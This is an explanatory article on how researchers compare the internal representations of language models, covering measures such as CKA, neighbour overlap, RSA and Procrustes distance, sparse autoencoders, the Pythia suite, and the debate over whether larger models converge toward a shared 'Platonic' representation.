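# How the Similarity of Language Models' Internal Representations Changes with Model Size and Training

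## How the representations of two language models are compared

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers on its way to predicting the next word. Two models with different starting weights produce different numbers for the same text, but they can still arrange texts in similar ways. For example, both may place translations of a word close together and unrelated words far apart. They can also come to encode some of the same properties of text. Research on representational similarity measures the extent of this agreement. For language models, most of this research asks whether the agreement grows with model size and training. Much of it responds to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks converge toward one shared statistical model of reality as they scale, even if they are trained on different kinds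 of data, such as images and text.

Whether the evidence supports a claim about how similar two models' representations are depends a good deal on the measure used. The same pair of models can score near 1 on one measure and much lower on another.

### Layers, the residual stream and arbitrary coordinates

Most of the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token position and adds it to the vector already there. Part of the update comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and part comes from a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and the number of entries in that vector is the model's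 width. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A model's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations there, usually taken at the input's last token or averaged over its tokens.

To compare two models, researchers run the same *n* inputs through both and choose a layer in each. They stack the vectors from those layers as the rows of two matrices, *X* for the first model and *Y* for the second. Matching rows of *X* and *Y* represent the same input, but columns in the same position don't correspond, and the matrices may have different numbers of columns.

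Having the same width doesn't make two models' representations comparable coordinate by coordinate. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment. Multiplying a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix *M*, and the weights that follow by the inverse of *M*, produces an identical model with entirely different coordinates. The paper counts the residual stream among the spaces with no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out no particular axes. Inside a feed-forward network, however, an activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so single coordinates (neurons) can carry a meaning.

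In practice, the axes of a trained transformer's residual stream are special to some degree. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which rescales the update for each coordinate separately. But axis 7 in one training run has no particular relation to axis 7 in another, so a comparison can't assume that the columns match.

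A similarity score must therefore stay the same under some changes of coordinates, but it is hard to decide which ones. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, sort the candidates into groups. The mildest change is reordering the columns. Rotations and reflections, which include these reorderings, preserve every distance and angle. Other changes multiply all vectors by a single number or shift them all by the same amount. Invertible linear maps can distort the space much more, since they may stretch one direction tenfold and leave another unchanged.

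Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a similarity score should react to some invertible linear maps, even though the next layer can always undo them. First, they prove that a score unaffected by any such map gives the same result for every full-rank representation whose width is at least the number of inputs. With 4,000 sentences and a model 5,120 wide, the score would carry no information. Second, training is sensitive to stretching. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks with different starting weights end up with similar directions of large variance. A score that ignores the scale of directions cannot detect that similarity. They therefore choose a score that does not change under rotation and overall rescaling but does change under an uneven stretch.

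### Four measures

That score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, with the mean of every column subtracted first,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖ with subscript *F* is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula looks as if it compared columns, but the numerator equals another quantity: take every pair of inputs, multiply their dot product in the first model by their dot product in the second, and add up. Each model thus supplies an *n*-by-*n* table of similarities between inputs, and CKA compares the tables. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

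Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses much less of each table. For every input *i*, list its *k* nearest inputs in the first model, N_X(*i*), and in the second, N_Y(*i*), and average the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, or on anything beyond the *k*-th. Two unrelated models would still share some neighbours by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that raw CKA also has a chance level above zero, and that this level rises with width.

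Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came to machine learning from neuroscience. It takes each model's table of distances between inputs, D_X and D_Y, reads off the entries above the diagonal so that each pair counts once, and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\big(\mathrm{upper}(D_X),\ \mathrm{upper}(D_Y)\big)$$

Here ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation, so the score depends only on the order of the distances. Some studies instead use the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which also depends on how large the distances are.

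The Procrustes map is the odd one out, since it yields a translation between the models as well as a number. It is the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings the first model's vectors as close as possible to the second's, and the distance left over is

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^{2}+\lVert Y\rVert_F^{2}-2\,\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_{*}}$$

with ‖·‖ and a star for the sum of the singular values. If the singular value decomposition of *X*ᵀ*Y* is *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, then *Q* = *UV*ᵀ. As Klabunde and colleagues note, the right-hand expression also works when the widths differ. The map then acts as a rotation on the directions it can match and drops the rest.

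In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each word, the direction in a model's residual stream that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a Procrustes map between two language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Pushing the second model along a direction carried over from the first raised its tendency to produce the intended word. The effect was 92% as large as with an unrestricted linear map, so letting the map stretch as well as rotate added little for steering.

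The table sets out how the four measures respond to a change in one model's space, with ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distances throughout.

| Change to one model | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap | RSA (rank correlation) | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | none | none | none | none |
| Same scale factor for all vectors | none | none | none | changes, unless both are first scaled to unit size |
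| Same shift for all vectors | none | none | none | changes, unless both are first centred |
| Uneven stretch | changes | changes only if neighbour lists change | changes only if the order of distances changes | changes |

The choice of distance can affect which transformations leave a similarity score unchanged. With cosine distance, adding the same vector to every representation can change which ones are nearest neighbours. With correlation distance, even a rotation can change an RSA score, because correlation distance subtracts from each vector the mean of its coordinates, and that mean depends on the axes.

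### Four words, rotated and stretched

For example, suppose a model represents words in two dimensions, with *cat* at (5, 4), *house* at (−5, 4), and their French translations *chat* at (5, −4) and *maison* at (−5, −4). The first coordinate depends on a word's meaning and the second on its language. Each word's nearest neighbour is its translation, at distance 8. The other word in the same language is at distance 10, and the remaining word is at about 12.8.

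Turning the whole space by 90 degrees moves *cat* to (−4, 5), *chat* to (4, 5), *house* to (−4, −5) and *maison* to (4, −5). Comparing the models coordinate by coordinate would show no similarity, because the first coordinates of the two models have a correlation of zero. In the CKA calculation, *X*ᵀ*X* has 100 and 64 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while *X*ᵀ*Y* has 100 and −64 off the diagonal. The numerator is 100² + 64² = 14,096 and the denominator is √14,096 × √14,096, so the score is 1. No distance has changed, so neighbour overlap and RSA are also 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0.

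Go back to the original and stretch the meaning axis threefold. *Cat* is now at (15, 4), *chat* at (15, −4), *house* at (−15, 4) and *maison* at (−15, −4). The three distances from each word become 8, 30 and about 31. Translations are still nearest and the order has not changed, so neighbour overlap stays at 1 for *k* = 1 and for *k* = 2, and rank-based RSA stays at 1. CKA does not. *X*ᵀ*Y* has 300 and 64 on its diagonal and *Y*ᵀ*Y* has 900 and 64, which gives

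$$\frac{300^2+64^2}{\sqrt{100^2+64^2}\;\sqrt{900^2+64^2}}\approx\frac{94{,}096}{107{,}124}\approx 0.88$$

RSA with Pearson correlation also drops, to about 0.84. The Procrustes distance is 20, because each of the four words has moved by 10 and no rotation can undo this. Part of that distance is due to size, but scaling both sets of points to unit size still leaves a distance of 0.41.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, generalise this example by ranking three kinds of agreement between models from strongest to weakest. If two models agree on all distances up to a common factor, they agree on the order of the distances, which means they also agree on every neighbour list. Neither implication holds in reverse. A perfect CKA therefore guarantees perfect neighbour overlap, but perfect overlap guarantees little about CKA.

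The guarantee holds only for perfect scores, though. For example, one model might place a hundred inputs in two tight clusters of fifty, far apart, while the second keeps the clusters but shuffles the members within each. CKA then stays close to 1, because the gap between the clusters produces nearly all of the large dot products. Overlap at *k* = 10 falls to around 0.2, the share expected when ten neighbours are drawn at random from forty-nine. One measure can therefore fall while the other holds steady, because CKA mostly reflects the broad layout of the inputs and neighbour overlap mostly reflects the fine layout. How fine depends on the test set. Shi and colleagues point out that adding inputs while holding *k* fixed brings the neighbours closer, so overlap then compares the same two models at shorter range.

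### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

In the four-word example, each axis had a meaning. Real models have thousands of axes, which usually have no clear meaning, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead. A feature is a property of the input that a model encodes, such as "this text is French". This definition is not settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, which seems too broad; any property a human can understand, which would exclude properties that models have discovered and people have not; and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last, though they acknowledge that it is slightly circular. It also assumes that large networks learn the same features, which comparisons between models are supposed to test.

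Researchers usually assume that features are linear. Under this assumption, each feature *i* has a direction *Wᵢ*, and when several features are active with strengths *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, the representation is the sum *x₁W₁* + *x₂W₂* + …. A model of width 512 has room for exactly 512 directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with width. In superposition, a representation uses these extra directions to hold more features than it has dimensions.

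Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a toy network that compresses five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then tries to recover them. When most features are active together, the network gives the two most important ones an axis each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so the features interfere. When one is active at strength 1, each of its two neighbours reads about 0.31, which a threshold can filter out. But when the two features on either side of a third are active together, the absent third reads 0.62 and the two active ones read only 0.19. Superposition is therefore useful only if this rarely happens, which is why sparsity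 matters. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats a version of the toy network in which all features matter equally, and shows that directions can stay at right angles as long as the represented features do not outnumber the network's width in dimensions, but have to overlap beyond that point.

This matters when comparing models of different sizes, because a wider model can represent more features, or the same features with less overlap, and either would change the geometry of its representations.

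A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for pulling features back out of superposition. It is a small separate network, trained on the activations of a finished model, that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as an encoder and a decoder:

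$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here *x* is the activation vector, *b*_pre and *b*_enc are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of *z* is a latent, and the matching column of *W*_dec is its direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^{2}+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

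The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term also shrinks the useful activations, so Gao and colleagues prefer a TopK version, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, sets the others to zero and doesn't need this penalty.

A latent is only a candidate for a feature. Some latents are dead, meaning that they never fire after some point in training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's latents died without countermeasures, and that 7% died with countermeasures in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents are features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with a single active latent per input would reconstruct perfectly by covering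 the space with points, but would reveal no structure. Reconstruction is also incomplete in practice. When they fed the activations rebuilt by the 16-million-latent dictionary back into GPT-4, its predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary, since a latent in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

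Researchers compare the features of two models by matching latents whose activations rise and fall together on the same text, or by training a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once.

### Geometry, features and mechanism

Two models can be similar in geometry, features or mechanism, and researchers do not always specify which they have measured. Geometry is how a model's representations of different inputs are positioned relative to each other. Features are the properties those representations encode. Mechanism is which attention heads, neurons or other components perform each computation.

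The stretched four-word model shows that the first can change while the rest stay the same. If its next layer divides the meaning axis by three before using it, the model computes exactly what the original did, with the same components in the same roles. Both of its features also remain as directions, yet CKA between the two models is 0.88. Murphy and Brostow state that the same holds for any invertible change of basis at a layer, provided the later layers compensate for it. The effect of a given push at that layer on the output does not depend on the basis, so they compare models by those effects.

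A missing feature can be just as hard to detect from the geometry. For example, we could add a third coordinate to the original model that is +½ for *cat* and *maison* and −½ for the other two words. It might record whether the word occurred earlier in the text. CKA between the models with and without this coordinate is 0.99996, and their neighbour lists are identical. A feature with little variance hardly changes any of these scores, even if the model relies on it.

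The clearest cases of similar representations without shared mechanisms come from models with different kinds of components. State-space models such as Mamba process text through a running state and have no attention heads. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports that the final layers of five language models from four organisations, including one state-space model, could be aligned in a common space using only rotations. An input's vector in one model could be matched to the same input in another 91 to 93% of the time. The alignment did not extend to the middle layers or to mathematical and logical notation. Models that learn the same tasks can also differ in their representations. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), small recurrent networks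 learned the same three tasks, but their representations still grouped by architecture when compared with CKA.

Similarity in output is distinct from similarity in representations. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained transformers, Mamba models and recurrent RWKV models on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the models' log-probabilities for words correlated at 0.93 or more across architectures and random seeds. This is little evidence that their representations are similar, because models that behave alike may still have quite dissimilar representations. Klabunde and colleagues reason that a difference in behavior does imply a difference in representations at some layer, unless the final output step accounts for it.

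### The Pythia suite

Many of the experiments on size and training use the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI built for studying how models change with scale and over training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight transformers with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. The suite has since gained smaller versions with 14 and 31 million parameters, which Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) also use in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*. PolyPythias adds nine random seeds for the sizes up to 410 million parameters.

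| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 0.0010 |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0003 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 0.0003 |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 0.0002 |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 |
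| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 |

Within each copy of the suite, every model was trained on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer. Each training step processed 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, regardless of model size. Training ran for 143,000 steps, or just under 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints per model: the untrained weights, each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and every thousandth step.

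Some papers report results in steps, others in tokens or as a share of training. For Pythia they convert as follows.

| Step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 0.0007% |
| 16 | 34 million | 0.01% |
| 128 | 268 million | 0.09% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.4% |
| 4,000 | 8.4 billion | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% |
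| 33,000 | 69 billion | 23% |
| 65,000 | 136 billion | 45% |
| 100,000 | 210 billion | 70% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

Armeni and colleagues found that the ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text starts to rise after about 1 billion tokens and levels off near 4 billion in the larger models. In Pythia, that is roughly steps 500 to 2,000. Only three checkpoints were released in that range (512, 1,000 and 2,000), so they can be used to date such a change only roughly. On the deduplicated text, which has about 207 billion tokens, a second pass over the data begins near step 99,000. This conversion from tokens to steps does not apply to other suites. The models of Michaelov and colleagues were trained on 524,288 tokens per step, so their step 80 corresponds to Pythia's step 20.

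The design removes the most obvious confounder, training data. By step 10,000, the 160M and 2.8B models have been trained on the same text, so the data cannot explain a difference between them at that step. The design also allows comparisons between two steps of a single model, whose architecture stays the same throughout training. Few other collections of models allow both comparisons.

Width and depth mostly increase with model size in the table while the learning rate falls, so a trend with size could be due to any of the three. The 1.0B model is an exception, with fewer layers than the 410M model but twice the width. It also has the same width as the 1.4B model but two-thirds of the depth, while the 2.8B and 6.9B models have the same depth but different widths. These three pairs are the closest the suite comes to a controlled comparison, though the learning rate differs within the last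 two.

Larger models are also trained less thoroughly for their size. The same 300 billion tokens provide more than 4,000 tokens per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B model, so comparing final checkpoints mixes the effect of size with the effect of how thoroughly each model was trained.

The models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. This makes differences between sizes easy to interpret, but similarities are hard to interpret because the shared training data alone may explain them. Determining whether the models would have been similar anyway requires models trained on other text.

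## Whether larger models converge: the vision and language comparison and its correction for chance

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on images and networks trained on text should approach the same representation as they improve. A photograph of a street and a written description of it are both partial records of the same scene, and in their view a network has to capture the statistics of the underlying world to model either kind of record well. They call the shared representation the platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. They also note that networks with different kinds of input may never converge completely, because touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

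### The evidence from images and captions

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with each other. The models had different architectures, objectives and training sets, and the researchers grouped them by how well they did on a benchmark of varied visual tasks. Models in the more successful groups had more nearest neighbours in common on a set of scene photographs.

The researchers compared language models with vision models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and treated each picture and its caption as one input. They computed the overlap between the two models' neighbour lists, with *k* = 10 and 1,024 picture–caption pairs, and kept the score of the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that predicted web text better overlapped more with the vision models, and the relationship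 was roughly linear. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without any text, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The overlap itself is low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and obtained 0.135. On average, a picture and its caption shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours expected by chance.

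These results do not compare language models with each other. Two language models can both move toward the same vision model without moving toward each other, because at this level of overlap each could share one or two neighbours with the vision model and none with the other language model. Their lists would be certain to overlap if each contained more than half of the vision model's list. Overlap with the vision model also rises with performance, which usually increases with size but depends on training data and training length too.

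### Why more capable networks might agree

Huh and colleagues propose three causes for convergence. First, each additional task a model must solve rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that must solve many tasks. Second, larger networks can compute more functions. If there is a best representation, two large networks can both find it, whereas two small ones may both be unable to reach it and end up with different substitutes. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions among those that fit the data, and if this tendency strengthens with size, large networks have less room to differ.

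These arguments concern what a network computes, but a task can determine the computation without determining the geometry of the representations. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. The second matrix can undo any invertible change to the compressed vectors. They trained many such networks from different starting weights and counted two runs as agreeing if their CKA score was at least 0.99. With plain gradient descent, none of 500 pairs of runs agreed, even in the limit of unlimited data, and none agreed on neighbour lists either. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, agreement became reliable from about 4,000 training examples. More data alone therefore doesn't guarantee a shared geometry, although standard training recipes include weight decay, which may be enough to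 produce one.

### How width raises CKA by chance

Gröger and colleagues identified a more basic problem with the measurements, which is that the chance level of CKA rises with model width. Larger models are usually wider, so they can appear more similar for this reason alone.

The effect can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose two models of width *d* represent *n* inputs as pure noise. Every coordinate is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1, so the models have nothing in common. This noise is called isotropic because it varies equally in all directions. Linear CKA divides the squared size of the covariance between the models by the product of the sizes of their own covariances.

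Each entry of the covariance between the models is zero on average, but the formula squares the entries, and because the sample is finite, each square has an expected value of 1/(*n* − 1). The numerator adds up *d*² of these squares, so its expected value is *d*²/(*n* − 1), as Gröger and colleagues prove.

The denominator contains each model's covariance with itself. Its *d* diagonal entries are close to 1, and the remaining entries are chance correlations of the same size as before. Adding up the expected squares gives

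$$d\left(1+\frac{2}{n-1}\right)+\frac{d(d-1)}{n-1}=\frac{d(n+d)}{n-1}$$

Dividing one expected value by the other gives the approximate chance level:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d(n+d)/(n-1)}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models of width 512 score about 512/1,536 = 0.33, and two of width 4,096 score about 4,096/5,120 = 0.80. When the widths differ, the chance level is the geometric mean of the chance levels for each width. For a vision model of width 768, the chance level rises from 0.38 to 0.59 as the language model's width grows from 512 to 4,096.

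In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles, so each input is similar only to itself. Each model's table of similarities between inputs then has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA counts the matching diagonals as agreement. Gröger and colleagues also prove that when noisy representations share part of their signal, CKA still approaches 1 as width grows at a fixed number of inputs, whatever its true value.

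The chance level of neighbour overlap, by contrast, does not depend on width. In two unrelated models, an input's two neighbour lists are random selections of *k* from the other *n* − 1 inputs. They share *k*²/(*n* − 1) members on average, or a fraction *k*/(*n* − 1) of each list. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.0098.

Real activations have a lower chance level for CKA than isotropic noise, because they vary strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others. Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all ways of shuffling the inputs of one model:

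$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here the λ are the variances along a model's principal directions, and PR, the participation ratio, is an effective number of dimensions. If the variance is spread equally over 40 directions, PR is 40. For isotropic noise, PR is about *nd*/(*n* + *d*), which gives the earlier formula. Two models of width 4,096 with a PR of 40 would have a chance level of 0.04, not 0.80.

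In practice, width still affects the score that two models need to beat chance. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models within two families whose members differ in width but share a training recipe. On the same 1,024 images, that score rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

### The best pair of layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs to compare, and so more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected highest score among *M* pairs of unrelated layers is at most a constant plus a term that grows with the square root of log *M*. That term is about 18% larger for two 32-layer models, which have 1,024 pairs of layers, than for two 12-layer models, which have 144. Neighbouring layers resemble each other,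 so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than these counts.

For CKA, the search has a second effect, which may well be larger. The chance level of ordinary CKA varies across layers with their effective dimension, so a search can select layers where it is high. By contrast, with 1,024 inputs, chance scores at a single pair of layers vary little. By a formula in Shi and colleagues, the typical chance deviation of debiased CKA, a version corrected to average zero for unrelated models, is only about 0.0014.

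Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and depth with null calibration. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each caption faces a random picture, and repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data. Every layer gets the same shuffle, and the analysis includes the search for the best pair of layers. After at least 200 shuffles, they set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of the scores and rescale the original score *s*:

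$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1 and sets any score at or below the threshold to 0. For example, suppose a small model scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.33, and a large model scores 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80. The raw score nearly doubles, but the calibrated score rises only from 0.18 to 0.20.

### The corrected test

Gröger and colleagues used this method to repeat the comparison of vision and language models. They paired each of 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with each of 17 vision models from five families, and compared the 204 pairs on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's rank in capability, before and after calibration.

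| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For linear CKA, capability accounts for 74% of the variation in raw scores but 20% of the variation in calibrated scores, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.45. Calibration therefore removes most of the tendency for similarity to grow with capability, but not all of it. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap.

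Likewise, neighbour overlap between language models and the two largest video models rose with the language model's capability, but calibrated CKA did not. Overlap with smaller video models stayed limited however capable the language model was.

Gröger and colleagues therefore replace the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker one, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on local neighbourhood relationships, meaning which inputs are near which. They do not claim that networks converge on the distances between inputs, even short ones. They tested short distances with a version of CKA in which the similarity of two inputs falls off with distance as exp(−distance²/2σ²). At the narrowest setting, σ = 0.1, most pairs of models were no more similar than expected by chance.

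That test is weak evidence, however. Koepke and colleagues report that among 1,024 pictures, a picture's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 averages 0.80. For vectors of unit length, this is a squared distance of 0.4, for which the formula gives about two billionths at σ = 0.1. If the test used vectors of that length, almost every entry off the diagonal was effectively zero, which left little to compare between two models.

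### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on how similar each pair is, while neighbour overlap covers only close pairs and ignores exactly how similar they are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that Gröger and colleagues cannot tell which difference explains their result. Models might converge locally but not globally, or they might converge at every scale, but only on which inputs are related and not on how far apart they are.

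To separate these, You and colleagues used minimum spanning trees to build a global measure that ignores exact distances. A minimum spanning tree connects all *n* inputs with the *n* − 1 links that have the smallest total length. One way to build it is to go through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and add a link whenever it joins two groups that are still separate. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. For unrelated models, it averages 2/*n*, or about 0.002 with 1,024 inputs, regardless of the models' width.

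They then made both neighbour overlap and spanning-tree overlap sensitive to distance. Each neighbour or link that the two models share receives a weight

$$w=\left(\frac{\text{shorter of its two distances}}{\text{longer of its two distances}}\right)^{1/t}$$

where the two distances, one from each model, are first put on a common scale and *t* sets the tolerance. They calibrated all scores as Gröger and colleagues had done, including the search over layers. When distances did not count, agreement between vision and language models generally rose with capability on both measures. As the tolerance shrank, agreement weakened and the trend flattened on both. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, and much less on distances.

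The tolerances were very strict. At *t* = 1, a shared link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps 91% of its weight. At *t* = 0.01, which the paper calls moderate, the same link keeps less than a hundredth of a percent, and a link whose lengths differ by only 1% loses more than 60%. Nearly every score at the strictest tolerances must therefore be close to zero, so the flat trend there is unsurprising. The decline between *t* = 1 and *t* = 0.01 is more informative.

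Shi and colleagues dispute that spanning-tree overlap is a global measure. The tree always includes the link from an input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the input's shortest link. In the four-word example, two of the tree's three links join a word to its translation, and only the third connects the two groups. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the links shared by the two models' trees were nearest-neighbour links.

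Such links already make up about 85% of each tree, so that figure was likely to be similar whatever the models had learned. Any evidence for global agreement has to come from the remaining links, which bridge local groups. Shi and colleagues found that models shared more of these bridges than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs, which shows that vision and language models have some structure in common beyond nearest neighbours. For the BLOOMZ family, however, they could not establish that this agreement grows with size (the trend was 0.57, with *p* = 0.23).

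On distances, the same experiments support You and colleagues but count against an explanation from Gröger and colleagues, who suggest that different training methods produce different distance scales but preserve the order of the neighbours. If so, an increasing function should convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted the best such function for each of the 136 pairs of models. At the median, it removed about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did. The models rank the distances between many pairs of inputs differently, and changing the scale cannot correct that.

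Shi and colleagues organise all these tests in a "lattice of alignment criteria". A criterion consists of a relation between inputs (such as the neighbour lists), a tolerance, and a procedure that includes the choice of layers and any calibration. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Their ranking follows one path down the lattice, from all distances to the order of distances to neighbour lists. Spanning trees lie on a second branch, which splits off below the order of distances. Two models can have identical neighbour lists and different spanning trees, or the reverse. The two branches overlap only in part; for example, both determine each input's single nearest neighbour.

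In these terms, the Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the top of the lattice, while neighbour overlap is evidence from near the bottom. This explains how studies of the same models can disagree without any of them being wrong, but it doesn't settle which level of the lattice larger models reach.

### Larger test sets

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. In a varied set of 1,024 captioned pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so a vision model and a language model can share that neighbour because the set contains no alternative. With millions of captioned pictures, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption about a car of the same make.

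Koepke and colleagues measured the effect by keeping the same 1,024 queries and enlarging the collection they searched for each model's neighbours. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, when the collection grew to 15 million pairs, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at *k* = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at *k* = 1. Overlap remained stable only when *k* stayed at one hundredth of the collection's size, which means comparing lists of 10,000 neighbours for a million pairs.

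They also found that the rise with language-model capability was much weaker when measured on a million pairs, and that it levelled off among more recent language models even in the original setup. Gröger and colleagues used language models from 2022 and 2023, so their calibrated trend does not contradict that levelling off.

Chance cannot explain the fall in overlap. With 15 million inputs, the chance level at *k* = 10 is 0.0000007, so an overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance, compared with 14 times chance in the small set. Although this larger multiple could be read as stronger evidence of shared structure, Koepke and colleagues argue that it indicates partial, coarse agreement, because the overlap is under 1% and identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They think vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

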